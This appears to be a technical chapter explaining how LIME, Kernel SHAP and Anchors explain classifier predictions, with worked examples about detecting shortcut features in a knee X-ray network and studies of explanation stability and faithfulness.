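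According to SLDS LMU's lecture slides *LIME Pitfalls*, there is no automatic procedure for choosing the neighbourhood. One proposed solution is the Gower distance, which needs no kernel width. But even distant points then keep some weight, so the surrogate becomes more global than local.

The spread of LIME's samples can matter more than the kernel. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* on artificial data with eight features. A small decision tree split the inputs into six groups, mainly by the first three features, and within each group a different set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one input from each group, recording the top three features each time. LIME mostly chose the features that divided the groups, and in three groups these displaced the features that determined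 the label. For one of those inputs, Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth, and LIME then identified the three locally important features.

Neither answer is simply wrong. A large enough change to one of the first three features would move the input into another group, where a different rule applies, so the forest depends on those features over long distances. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know which kind of dependence she is measuring. For example, if the knee network relies on the tag only for X-rays from one portable scanner, sampling from the whole range of X-rays could hide that reliance.

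### Different seeds

A number called the random seed fixes all of LIME's random draws. Two runs with different seeds use different masks and so produce different coefficients, even for the same classifier and input. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the sample weights. Weighting reduces the influence of distant copies that follow a different pattern, but it also leaves fewer copies with a substantial effect on the coefficients.

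The closer the coefficients are, the more often the noise changes their ranking. Suppose that with unlimited queries the tag's coefficient would be 0.10 and the kneecap's 0.08, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the kneecap will rank above the tag in about 24% of runs. Four times as many queries would halve the standard errors and reduce that share to about 8%.

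In Zhang and colleagues' tests on text, the stability of LIME's explanations varied between documents. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about electronics from messages about cryptography, then used LIME to explain its prediction for each of two messages 100 times. LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time for one message, but most of the words it picked for the other had no clear connection with either subject. When they repeated the test with messages about Christianity and atheism, the selected words changed between runs.

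Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, also measured how much explanations vary between runs. They explained classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic from 32 features, with 30 runs per setting and 5,000 altered inputs per run. They compared the ten highest-ranked features from each run using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. In one of their less stable settings, which drew altered values from a normal distribution, the average similarity was 0.71, or about eight shared features out of ten. Two lists drawn at random would share about three. With values from a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail on one side, the similarity reached 0.99 in one setting. Both figures come from surrogates that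 were decision trees, not LIME's usual linear model, and the study explained only three network connections per classifier.

Even the parts an image is divided into can change between runs because, according to LIME's documentation, the segmentation algorithm also gets a random seed unless the analyst supplies one. Fixing every seed makes an explanation repeatable but no more accurate. The engineer would see the same draw each time, with no sign that another seed would have ranked the kneecap first.

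### Near-identical inputs

Explanations can also differ between two almost identical inputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported in 2018 that LIME's explanations can be stable for linear models but are not always stable for nonlinear ones. In SLDS LMU's illustration of this finding, neighbouring points received similar coefficients when the classifier was a logistic regression, but different ones when it was a random forest that had learned a circular boundary.

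This kind of variation is harder to interpret than variation between seeds. On a circular boundary, the direction that changes the prediction fastest differs from place to place, so a faithful explanation should change too. If a classifier's output jumps sharply, two inputs on either side of the jump may need quite different explanations. Knab and colleagues point out that a user who sees unstable explanations can't tell whether the method or the model is responsible.

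If the engineer explains each of two similar X-rays twenty times and the explanations for each X-ray are consistent, sampling noise is not the cause of the difference between the two X-rays' explanations. The segmentation may still be the cause, since a slight change in brightness can move the boundary of a region. She should therefore use the same regions for both X-rays where possible.

### Making explanations more stable

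The simplest response to instability is to measure it, and Visani and colleagues proposed two stability indices for doing so by running LIME repeatedly on one input. One index measures how consistently the runs select the same variables, and the other measures how closely the coefficients agree. An explanation can score well on the first index and badly on the second if the same three variables appear in every run with very different coefficients. The indices don't change LIME itself, so an analyst can use them to detect an unstable explanation but not to produce a better one.

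Wider kernels usually make explanations more stable because more samples count, but the explanations also tend to fit the classifier less closely. OptiLIME, also by Visani and colleagues, searches for a kernel width that balances stability and fit. In the example of the patient's weight, this would stop the analyst from choosing a width of 5 just because it gave the same answer every time. It can't help much with the half-grey X-rays, because changing the width doesn't add copies that the program never drew.

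S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, increases the number of queries until a statistical test indicates that another sample of altered copies would probably select the same features. In the example with the tag and the kneecap, it would keep querying because the two coefficients are close. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene describe the method as guaranteeing a level of consistency but requiring more computation. The increase can be large because halving the standard error takes four times as many queries. If two regions have exactly the same effect, no number of queries will settle their order.

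BayLIME, by Zhao and colleagues, adds prior knowledge to the surrogate. Each coefficient combines a value the analyst expects in advance with the value estimated from the samples. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene report that the method gave more stable coefficients and depended less on the kernel settings. For example, if the prior value for the tag is 0, two runs estimate 0.10 and 0.06, and the prior and the samples count equally, the results are 0.05 and 0.03. This halves the gap between the runs, but it also halves the tag's coefficient. Someone who doesn't suspect a shortcut is likely to set a low prior for it, or to take one from a source that doesn't account for it either.

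DLIME, by Zafar and Khan, removes the random sampling, so repeated runs agree. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the input, and fits the surrogate to the real examples in that cluster. Its overlap between runs was substantially higher than LIME's, but a small cluster can make the surrogate less accurate. A more serious weakness for detecting shortcuts is that a hospital tag can't get a meaningful coefficient if every X-ray in the nearest cluster has one. The tag also stays correlated with arthritis in real examples.

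GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, builds the distance weighting into the sampling. LIME with a width of 0.1 draws 1,000 half-grey images and then gives most of them almost no weight, whereas GLIME draws close copies more often, so every copy can count equally. According to Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, GLIME gave nearly identical explanations from run to run and matched the classifier much more closely than LIME did. GLIME is also the only one of these methods that directly addresses the shortage of near neighbours, provided the analyst chooses a sufficiently local distribution. If it reproduced LIME's default image settings, the average copy would still keep only about 26.5 of the 50 regions.

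### Stability after retraining

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, tested whether explanations still apply after a model is retrained. They trained six models to predict whether a shipment goes by air or by land and sea, repeating the training 20 times for each model on different random splits of the data. They then ranked the features with Kernel SHAP, averaged over 100 shipments, and compared the top five. The average Jaccard similarity between training runs was 0.80 for gradient boosting, 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for a small neural network. Between different types of model, it averaged 0.44, or about three shared features out of five, even though the models' accuracies were within four percentage points.

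They attribute the disagreement to real differences between the models. As evidence, they report that replacing the five top-ranked features with average values changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points when Kernel SHAP chose the features, 16.3 when LIME did, and 4.7 when the features were chosen at random. The rankings therefore identify features that the models use, but some of the disagreement could still come from noise, since a ranking can easily beat random choice and still put a few features in the wrong order. Because the models may differ, an auditor has to explain the exact network the hospital will deploy, not an earlier version or an equally accurate substitute.

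### Stable explanations that are wrong

Stability shows only that random variation in the sampling had little effect, and it can't reveal an error that occurs in every run. A program that returned the same list of features for every X-ray would be perfectly stable but uninformative. In the example of the network that needs 40 regions to recognise a knee, LIME gives the tag an unremarkable coefficient with almost every seed, so running it a hundred times would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong conclusion. The effects of grey paint described by Jain and colleagues may also recur in every run.

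Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, found that one explanation method can be more stable than another but less faithful. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time, on 32 data sets. To measure stability, they changed each input slightly 20 times and recorded how much the explanation changed. They scored faithfulness from −1 to 1 by how closely the features with high attributions matched those that changed the output when altered.

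They grouped the results by the models' F1 score, a measure of classification performance. For models scoring between 90% and 95%, on inputs that every model classified correctly, LIME's explanations changed by 0.18 on average and Kernel SHAP's by 1.36. LIME scored 0.13 on faithfulness, Kernel SHAP 0.28 and feature ablation 0.82. Feature ablation had an advantage because it alters features in much the same way as the test. LIME scored below Kernel SHAP in all ten performance groups for correctly classified inputs.

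The three methods differed little on a second faithfulness test, which removed the top-ranked features in order, so the size of LIME's disadvantage depends on the measure. Pereira and colleagues used only 200 altered copies and a kernel width of 0.1, and they suspect that LIME's faithfulness was erratic because the method is sensitive to settings such as the width.

Consistency can also lead people to trust conclusions that the explanation doesn't support. Zhang and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They had no access to the tool, so they trained a random forest to imitate its scores and ran LIME on the forest 50 times for each of two defendants. LIME consistently chose the same five features, including race and age. The researchers trusted these explanations because they were so consistent, and judged that COMPAS itself probably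 uses demographic features. But the forest had only a dozen or so variables, so it may have used race as a stand-in for something that COMPAS considers and the data set omits. Running LIME repeatedly on the forest can't rule out that possibility.

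## Fitting the linear model and measuring how well it fits

After the classifier scores the altered X-rays, LIME has a mask, an output and a sample weight for each one. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the masks. The fit is standard statistics, but it can give a small coefficient, or none, to a part of the X-ray that the classifier depends on heavily.

### The objective

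Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input *x* as the surrogate *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*)

The first term measures how badly the surrogate matches the classifier around *x*, and the second measures how complicated the surrogate is. For the first term they use a weighted sum of squared errors over all the altered copies:

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) = Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]²

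The symbols mean the following:

- *f* is the classifier's output for one class, such as the probability of arthritis.
- *z* is an altered copy of *x*, and *z*′ is its mask.
- *π*(*z*) is the copy's sample weight.
- *g* is the surrogate, which comes from a family of readable models such as linear models or decision trees.
- *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree.

A linear surrogate for an input with *d* parts has the form

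*g*(*z*′) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁′ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ′, with *n* = *d*

The intercept *w*₀ is the surrogate's output when every part is missing. The 2016 paper's formula has no intercept, which would force the surrogate to output 0 for a completely grey X-ray, but *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* includes one in its analysis of the released code.

The other numbers are the coefficients, in the same units as the classifier's output. If the hospital tag's region has a coefficient of 0.2, the surrogate's probability of arthritis is 0.2 higher with the region present than with it greyed out, regardless of which other regions are greyed out. The classifier itself might respond to the tag only in some of the altered copies, in which case the coefficient averages the tag's effect over the copies.

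The surrogate's output for the original input is the sum of the intercept and all the coefficients, and it can differ from the classifier's output. In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) used LIME on models that predict rain in Australia. In one case, afternoon humidity had a coefficient of 0.31 in favour of rain, although the model gave rain a probability of only 0.21. This is possible because other coefficients can be negative. But all six people they interviewed had trouble interpreting the coefficients when they first saw LIME's output, partly because the numbers didn't seem to add up.

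### Selecting K parts

Fifty coefficients are too many for most people to read, so Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most *K* nonzero coefficients. They enforce this limit by setting *Ω*(*g*) to infinity for any surrogate that uses more than *K* parts. Finding the best 10 of 50 regions exactly would mean comparing about 10 billion combinations, so LIME approximates the answer in two steps.

1. It selects the parts with the Lasso, a form of least squares with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A strong enough penalty makes every coefficient zero. As the program relaxes the penalty, parts enter the model, usually starting with those that best predict the outputs, and it stops when *K* parts have entered.
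2. It discards the Lasso's coefficients, which the penalty has made too small, and fits the *K* selected parts again by weighted least squares.

The released code fits the final model with ridge regression, which adds a mild penalty on squared coefficients. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the penalty makes virtually no difference with 5,000 altered copies and a reasonably wide kernel. It matters more with a narrow kernel. For an X-ray with 50 regions and a kernel width of 0.1, 1,000 altered copies have a combined sample weight of about 2, so the default penalty would shrink the coefficients by more than half.

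The limit *K* can hide a shortcut that is spread across the input. Suppose a faint watermark covers 20 regions, each with a coefficient of 0.03. Together they add 0.6 to the surrogate's output, but a list of five regions would show at most 0.15 of that. A single region with a coefficient of 0.05 would also rank above each of them. Readers can't tell whether a part missing from the list had no effect or fell just below the cut-off.

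Image explanations often leave out negative coefficients too. LIME typically highlights the five regions with the largest positive coefficients. The engineer might ask why the network gave a tagged X-ray some probability of "no arthritis". The tag counts against that class, so its coefficient is negative, and LIME leaves the region unmarked unless she also requests negative coefficients.

### Two shortcuts, either of which is enough

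Suppose a knee X-ray has a hospital tag in one corner and a date stamp in another. The network outputs 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.1 if neither is. For simplicity, the surrogate's only inputs are these two parts, and the program queries the network once for each of the four masks.

The two parts play the same role, so they get the same coefficient, *w*. If all the copies have equal sample weights, *w* is the average output with the tag present minus the average output with it absent:

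*w* = (0.9 + 0.9)/2 − (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.40

Now suppose the sample weight is 1 for the original, 0.5 for a copy with one part missing and 0.0625 for the copy with both missing. These are the values that LIME's kernel gives if distance is the number of missing parts and the kernel width is about 1.2. The surrogate outputs *w*₀ + 2*w* with both parts present, *w*₀ + *w* with one and *w*₀ with neither, so the weighted sum of squared errors is

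(0.9 − *w*₀ − 2*w*)² + 2 × 0.5 × (0.9 − *w*₀ − *w*)² + 0.0625 × (0.1 − *w*₀)²

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to *w*₀ and *w* are both zero, which gives two equations:

2.0625*w*₀ + 3*w* = 1.80625

3*w*₀ + 5*w* = 2.7

The solution is *w*₀ ≈ 0.71 and *w* ≈ 0.11.

The engineer could also skip the surrogate and remove only the tag. The output stays at 0.9 because the stamp is still there, so she measures an effect of 0.

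| Parts present | Network | Surrogate, equal sample weights | Surrogate, falling sample weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and stamp | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Tag only | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Stamp only | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The three results come from the same network and differ only in how much each copy counts. Removing the tag lowers the output by 0.8 if the stamp is missing but has no effect if the stamp is present. Weighting the samples equally averages these two effects and gives a coefficient of 0.40, which Kernel SHAP also produces by a different calculation. Weights that fall with distance from the original reduce the influence of the copy without either mark, so the coefficient approaches 0 as the kernel narrows.

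The network can therefore rely on a mark even if its coefficient is 0.11 or 0. If the hospital stops printing date stamps, the output for every X-ray will depend entirely on the tag. The network will also give a healthy knee a score of 0.9 if the X-ray has either mark.

LIME's default settings for images would work fairly well here. In an X-ray with 50 regions, about half of the altered copies that include the tag lack the stamp, and the tag and stamp would each get a coefficient only slightly below 0.40. Greying out half the regions helps to expose two shortcuts that can substitute for each other, but it would hide the tag if the network responded to it only when at least 40 regions were present.

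### What the coefficients settle at

Damien Garreau worked with Ulrike von Luxburg on tabular data and with Dina Mardaoui on text and images to derive formulas for the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of altered copies grows. They wanted to see whether LIME explains simple models correctly, since a method that fails on those can hardly be trusted on a deep network.

Their first paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, covers only linear models of tabular data and changes LIME's sample weights to simplify the mathematics. The later papers follow the released code closely and allow any classifier whose outputs are bounded, as probabilities are. All of them leave out the selection of *K* parts and the ridge penalty.

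The formulas are simplest when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally. For images and tables, a part's coefficient is then the classifier's average output over copies with the part, minus its average over copies without it. This calculation gave 0.40 for the tag, and it gives the same answer however many irrelevant regions the X-ray has. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found that a word's coefficient depends roughly on how far the average output with that word present exceeds the average with other words present.

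The formulas also show that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of many trees, so one can work out the explanation's coefficients tree by tree.

The proofs give little guidance on how many queries an analyst needs. For images, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that the coefficients are close to their limits if the number of copies is large compared with *d*⁷ times a factor that depends on the kernel width. For *d* = 50 regions and the default width, that product exceeds 10³⁹, while LIME draws 1,000 copies by default. A similar theorem in *GLIME* (2023) gives a sufficient number that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Both theorems give sufficient numbers of copies, but far fewer may be enough. In experiments on simple models by Garreau and his co-authors,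 LIME's coefficients clustered around the predicted values at or near the default settings.

### Models that LIME explains well

LIME passes several basic tests. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that if a model ignores a feature, LIME gives that feature a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. For a model that only checks whether a text contains a particular word, Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and all other words 0.

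They also consider a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words and a wide kernel, their formula gives "food" a coefficient of about 0.7, the other two about 0.2 each, and the remaining words close to zero. LIME identifies the right words and gives the largest coefficient to "food", which is sufficient alone, but removing any one of the three would leave the output at 1.

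LIME also explains linear text models well. These models usually take TF-IDF scores as input, which are high for words that are frequent in a document and rare in the collection. With a wide kernel, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's TF-IDF score and the model's coefficient for it. The factor of 1.36 is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

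For a linear image model, the result is exact at every kernel width. Each pixel contributes the model's coefficient for that pixel multiplied by the difference between its original and replacement values, and a region's coefficient is the sum of these contributions over its pixels.

Deep networks are not linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui tested whether this formula still predicts which regions LIME highlights. They replaced the model's own coefficients with integrated gradients, which average a network's gradient along a straight path from the replacement image to the original. For a small network with one hidden layer, the two methods' top five regions were almost identical, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.99. For three large networks, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.43, or roughly three shared regions out of five, compared with 0.05 for regions chosen at random. This suggests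 the theory is still somewhat useful for large networks, but agreement between two explanation methods doesn't establish that either is faithful.

### Important features with coefficients near zero

The same formulas identify cases where LIME misses a feature that matters, however many queries the analyst runs.

With tabular data, the surrogate can give a feature a coefficient of 0 even if the classifier's output rises linearly with that feature. Suppose a risk score is one tenth of a blood test result, and the average results in the four quartile bins are 3, 4, 5 and 8. To explain the score of a patient in the third bin, LIME's surrogate can only compare altered patients in that bin with altered patients in the other three. The average score is 0.5 in the third bin and (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.8)/3 = 0.5 across the others, so the blood test gets a coefficient of 0 although it alone determines the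 score. Changing the kernel width doesn't help, because LIME's default sample weights treat the other three bins alike.

*Explaining the Explainer* shows that the kernel width can cause a similar cancellation when sample weights depend on the actual distance between inputs. Its example model is 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, with eight more features that have no effect. At a width of 1, the first two features get coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, though their effects on the model's output are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient falls to zero. The width can also change the direction of an effect. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's tests on text, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a narrow width and in favour of it at the default.

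*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that, given enough queries, the explanation depends only on which bins the patient's values fall in. A patient whose blood test was never ordered and is recorded as 0 therefore gets the same explanation as a patient with a real low result if their values fall in the same bin for every feature, even if the classifier treats the two patients very differently.

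For images, the replacement value can hide a shortcut completely. By default, LIME's code fills each missing region with that region's average colour. Suppose the classifier is a linear model that adds up the brightness of all the pixels in one corner, where one hospital's scanner leaves a bright patch. Filling the corner with its average colour doesn't change the total brightness, so the corner's coefficient in LIME's explanation is exactly zero. Filling it with black would produce a large coefficient. A plain white label that forms its own region is also hidden, because filling it with its average colour leaves it white.

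A shortcut also gets smaller coefficients when the segmentation splits it across regions. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise, with black as the replacement value. If the whole shape lies in one region, that region's coefficient is 1. If the shape is spread over *p* regions, each gets about 1/2^(*p*−1) with a wide kernel, even if one of them contains only a sliver of the shape. The total shrinks when there are more than two regions, so the importance is not just divided evenly between them, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe it. A tag that falls across four regions would give each a coefficient of 0.125, for a total of 0.5, although replacing any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0.

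Each coefficient overstates the effect of removing that part alone in the example with the tag and the date stamp, and understates it in the example with the divided tag. The analyst can't tell from the coefficient which case she is dealing with, but she can find out by querying the classifier with one part missing and then with several missing together.

### Local R²

A linear surrogate can only add up separate effects, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that no faithful linear explanation may exist if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the match on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The usual measure is a weighted R², which Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, write as

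R² = 1 − Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² / Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *f̄*]²

where *f̄* is the classifier's average output on the altered copies, using the same sample weights. An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every output. An R² of 0 means it does no better than predicting the average each time.

For the network that responds to a tag or a date stamp, R² is 0.67 with equal sample weights and 0.21 with falling weights. The second surrogate nevertheless has a smaller typical error (the square root of the weighted average squared error), at 0.12 compared with 0.20. Its R² is lower because the copies with the most weight all have an output of 0.9, so there is little variation to explain. A low R² can mean that parts interact, that the output barely changes among the copies, or that the limit *K* has excluded parts that matter.

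Whatever the cause, the coefficients explain little of the classifier's behavior on the altered copies, so an auditor shouldn't draw conclusions from their ranking alone. This applies to the SLIC surrogates that Telnoff and colleagues fitted to scanned pages. Ribeiro and colleagues propose using the measure to choose between types of surrogate. For example, if a small decision tree matches the outputs much better than a linear model, the parts probably interact.

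Users can also misread R². After Dieber and Kirrane explained it to their six interviewees, four noticed that the values in LIME's output were low and began to doubt the model's predictions. A low R² is a reason to doubt the explanation, but the classifier may still be accurate.

A high local R² can also mislead, because it shows only that the surrogate fits the classifier well on the altered copies. Nanduri and colleagues take it to show that the coefficients represent the classifier's local behaviour well. The knee network in the earlier example responds to the tag only when at least 40 of the 50 regions are present. With fewer regions, it might output 0.018 times the number present. LIME's altered copies would almost certainly all have fewer than 40 regions, so a linear surrogate with a coefficient of 0.018 for every region would match the network exactly on all of them. It would also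 output 0.9 for the original X-ray. R² would be 1, and nothing in the explanation would single out the tag. If the engineer then erased only the tag, the surrogate would predict 0.882, but the network would output 0.1.

R² can also be high because the surrogate has fitted noise. The program normally calculates R² on the same copies it used for the fit, and 50 coefficients can match many accidental patterns. With 1,000 equally weighted copies, chance alone produces an R² of only about 0.05 when the regions have no real effect. With a kernel width of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 74, and an unpenalised surrogate could reach an R² of nearly 0.7 by chance. Calculating R² on a fresh set of altered copies would expose this overfitting, but it wouldn't reveal the tag in the last example, because the new copies would be half grey too. To detect the tag, the engineer would have to compare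 the surrogate with the network on realistic X-rays, such as the original with the tag painted over to match the background.

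## Kernel SHAP, rules and trees as local surrogates

A linear surrogate gives each part of an X-ray a single coefficient, which depends heavily on how the altered copies are weighted in the fit. For the network that responds to a hospital tag or a date stamp, different sample weights gave the tag a coefficient of 0.40, 0.11 or nearly 0. Kernel SHAP keeps the linear model but derives its sample weights from the Shapley value, a rule for sharing credit among the parts. Other methods replace the linear model with an if-then rule or a decision tree.

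### Averaging over orders

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a prediction, we can imagine removing every part of the X-ray and then putting the parts back one at a time in a random order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that part is put back, taken over all possible orders.

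The tag and the stamp can be added in only two orders. Whichever comes first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other then adds nothing. Each mark's average contribution is therefore (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.40.

For an input with *d* parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [*k*! (*d* − *k* − 1)! / *d*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of other parts, and *k* is the number of parts in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*.

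Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that additive explanations should use these values because no others meet three conditions:

- The intercept and the coefficients add up to the classifier's output for the original input.
- A part that is already missing from the input gets a coefficient of 0.
- If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, the part's coefficient does not fall.

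The conditions determine how to divide the credit, but a feature can still get a positive value when removing it would raise the score. In one of Lundberg and Lee's user tests, a sickness score was 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 0 for a patient with neither. Whichever symptom is added first contributes 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each gets the average, a Shapley value of 1. Lundberg and Lee report that people's own divisions of the score agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME's coefficients. Yet curing the cough of a patient with both symptoms would raise the score from 2 to 5.

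### Shapley values by regression

Fifty regions have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, so no program can try them all. Lundberg and Lee show that weighted least squares on masks gives the same values, provided that a mask with *k* of *d* parts has the sample weight

(*d* − 1) / [*C* × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

where *C* is the number of different masks that keep exactly *k* parts. This is Kernel SHAP. It has no kernel width and, in its basic form, no complexity penalty.

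The formula divides by zero when every part is kept and when every part is removed, so these two masks have infinite weight. In practice, the program enforces them as exact constraints. The intercept must equal the classifier's output with every part removed, and the intercept plus all the coefficients must equal its output for the original input. For the tag and the stamp, the intercept is 0.1 and the coefficients must add up to 0.8. The two remaining masks have equal weights, so least squares splits the 0.8 evenly.

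This additivity removes one source of confusion for the people Dieber and Kirrane interviewed, who noticed that LIME's numbers didn't seem to add up. The Kernel SHAP surrogate can still be inaccurate on other inputs. With only the tag present, it outputs 0.5, while the network outputs 0.9.

Kernel SHAP's sample weights also give "local" a different meaning than it has in LIME. With 50 regions, Kernel SHAP gives a copy that keeps only one region the same weight as a copy that lacks only one, whereas LIME gives the nearly empty copy practically no weight. A copy with 25 regions gets a tiny weight in Kernel SHAP, and all such copies together get less than a tenth of the total weight of the 50 copies that each lack one region.

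This helps with the network that responds to the tag only when at least 40 of the 50 regions are present. LIME's default sampling almost never draws such a copy, whereas about 35% of Kernel SHAP's total weight, excluding the two exact constraints, falls on copies with at least 40 regions. If the program draws masks in proportion to the weights, the tag's coefficient approaches 0.168 and every other region's is about 0.005, so the tag would stand out. Its coefficient is still far below the 0.8 drop in output when the engineer erases only the tag from the complete X-ray, because in most orders of adding regions, the tag is added before the network can recognise a knee.

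Kernel SHAP still depends on how the image is divided into regions and what replaces a missing region. It also needs many queries, but Lundberg and Lee found that on two decision trees it gave more accurate estimates than a method that samples the differences for each feature separately, using the same number of queries.

### Conditional and marginal replacement

Kernel SHAP can replace a missing feature with values from other inputs and average the model's outputs. Marginal replacement draws those values regardless of the features that are kept, while conditional replacement draws them only from inputs that match the kept features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional replacement, but to make the calculation practical they assume that the features are independent, which makes it equivalent to marginal replacement. If they also assume that the model is linear, they can use each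 missing feature's average value instead of many draws.

The choice matters in the earlier hospital example, where half the X-rays have both a tag and a white border and the rest have neither. The network outputs 0.9 for X-rays with a tag and 0.1 for those without one, and it ignores the border.

With marginal replacement, the program fills the tag's region from a random X-ray, which has a tag half the time. The average output is then 0.5, with or without the original border. The tag gets a Shapley value of 0.4 and the border gets 0.

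Conditional replacement gives the same result as the earlier generated replacements, because the tag always reappears when the border is kept. Each mark gets 0.2, although the network never uses the border.

Marginal replacement avoids this error by querying the network on X-rays that have a border but no tag. This hospital has no such X-rays, and if the network responded strangely to them, the coefficients would include that response. Conditional replacement avoids unrealistic inputs but, as Sarpong and Commey note, requires estimating how the features depend on one another. Conditional replacement suits an analyst who wants to know what a feature reveals about the likely output. The engineer wants to know which features the network relies on, and marginal replacement comes closer to measuring that.

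She also has to choose the X-rays that supply the replacements. If a share *p* of them have the tag, the tag's marginal coefficient in this example is 0.8 × (1 − *p*). If they all come from a clinic that tags every image, the coefficient is 0.

### Anchors

The engineer can't tell from a coefficient which other X-rays it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) illustrate the problem in *Anchors* with a sentiment classifier. LIME's explanation of "This movie is not bad" gives "not" a positive coefficient, but "not" counts against "good" in "not good", so a reader who applied the coefficient to other reviews could be misled. Their alternative is a rule, called an anchor, such as "if 'not' and 'bad' are present, the prediction is positive".

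A rule's coverage is the share of altered inputs that satisfy it, and its precision is the share of those inputs that keep the original prediction. Anchors looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Because it estimates precision from samples, it accepts a rule only when the true precision is very likely to reach that level.

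The search builds the rule step by step:

1. Start with an empty rule, which every altered input satisfies.
2. Make a candidate rule for each condition that could extend it, such as the presence of one more word.
3. Query the classifier on altered inputs that satisfy each candidate, and pick the candidate with the highest precision.
4. Stop if that candidate reaches the required precision. Otherwise, extend it again.

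To save queries in step 3, the program keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It repeatedly tests the candidate with the highest estimate against the rival whose interval has the highest upper bound, until it can separate them within a set tolerance. Adding one condition at a time can lead to a poor rule, so the full method uses beam search, which keeps several partial rules at once (*GANchors*, 2019). Longer rules usually have higher precision but lower coverage, so the search favours short ones. *MAnchors* (2025) describes lengthening a rule as a gradual move from a general explanation to a specific one. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version of the idea, also uses a rule's length to measure the effort of reading it.

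For an X-ray with both marks, the rule "if the tag is present, the network predicts arthritis" has a precision of 100%, because the prediction holds with or without the stamp. This is a clearer warning than a coefficient of 0.11. But the rule "if the stamp is present" is just as precise, and Anchors would return only one of them. If it returned the tag rule, the engineer could remove the tag from the training data and still have a network that relies on the stamp.

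#### Rules that Anchors found

Some published rules look like shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues used anchors to explain a system that answers questions about pictures. When shown a photograph and asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", the system answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". It gave the same answer to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" The altered question is nonsense, but the result suggests that the system used very little of the original question.

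Another rule describes a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested. The model predicted rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five earlier convictions whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. The rule is a good reason to investigate, but it gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. The model might make the same prediction for an otherwise identical white man, and an auditor would have to change the recorded race to find out.

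In the anchors user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately and with less effort with anchors than with linear explanations or no explanation. This is evidence that people can apply the rules, but predicting a model's behaviour is a different task from recognising a shortcut.

#### What anchors can miss

In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) analysed Anchors for text, assuming that the program checks every possible rule. They proved that a word the classifier ignores never appears in the chosen rule. For linear classifiers, the rule contains the words with the largest positive coefficients after each coefficient is multiplied by a factor that favours rare words.

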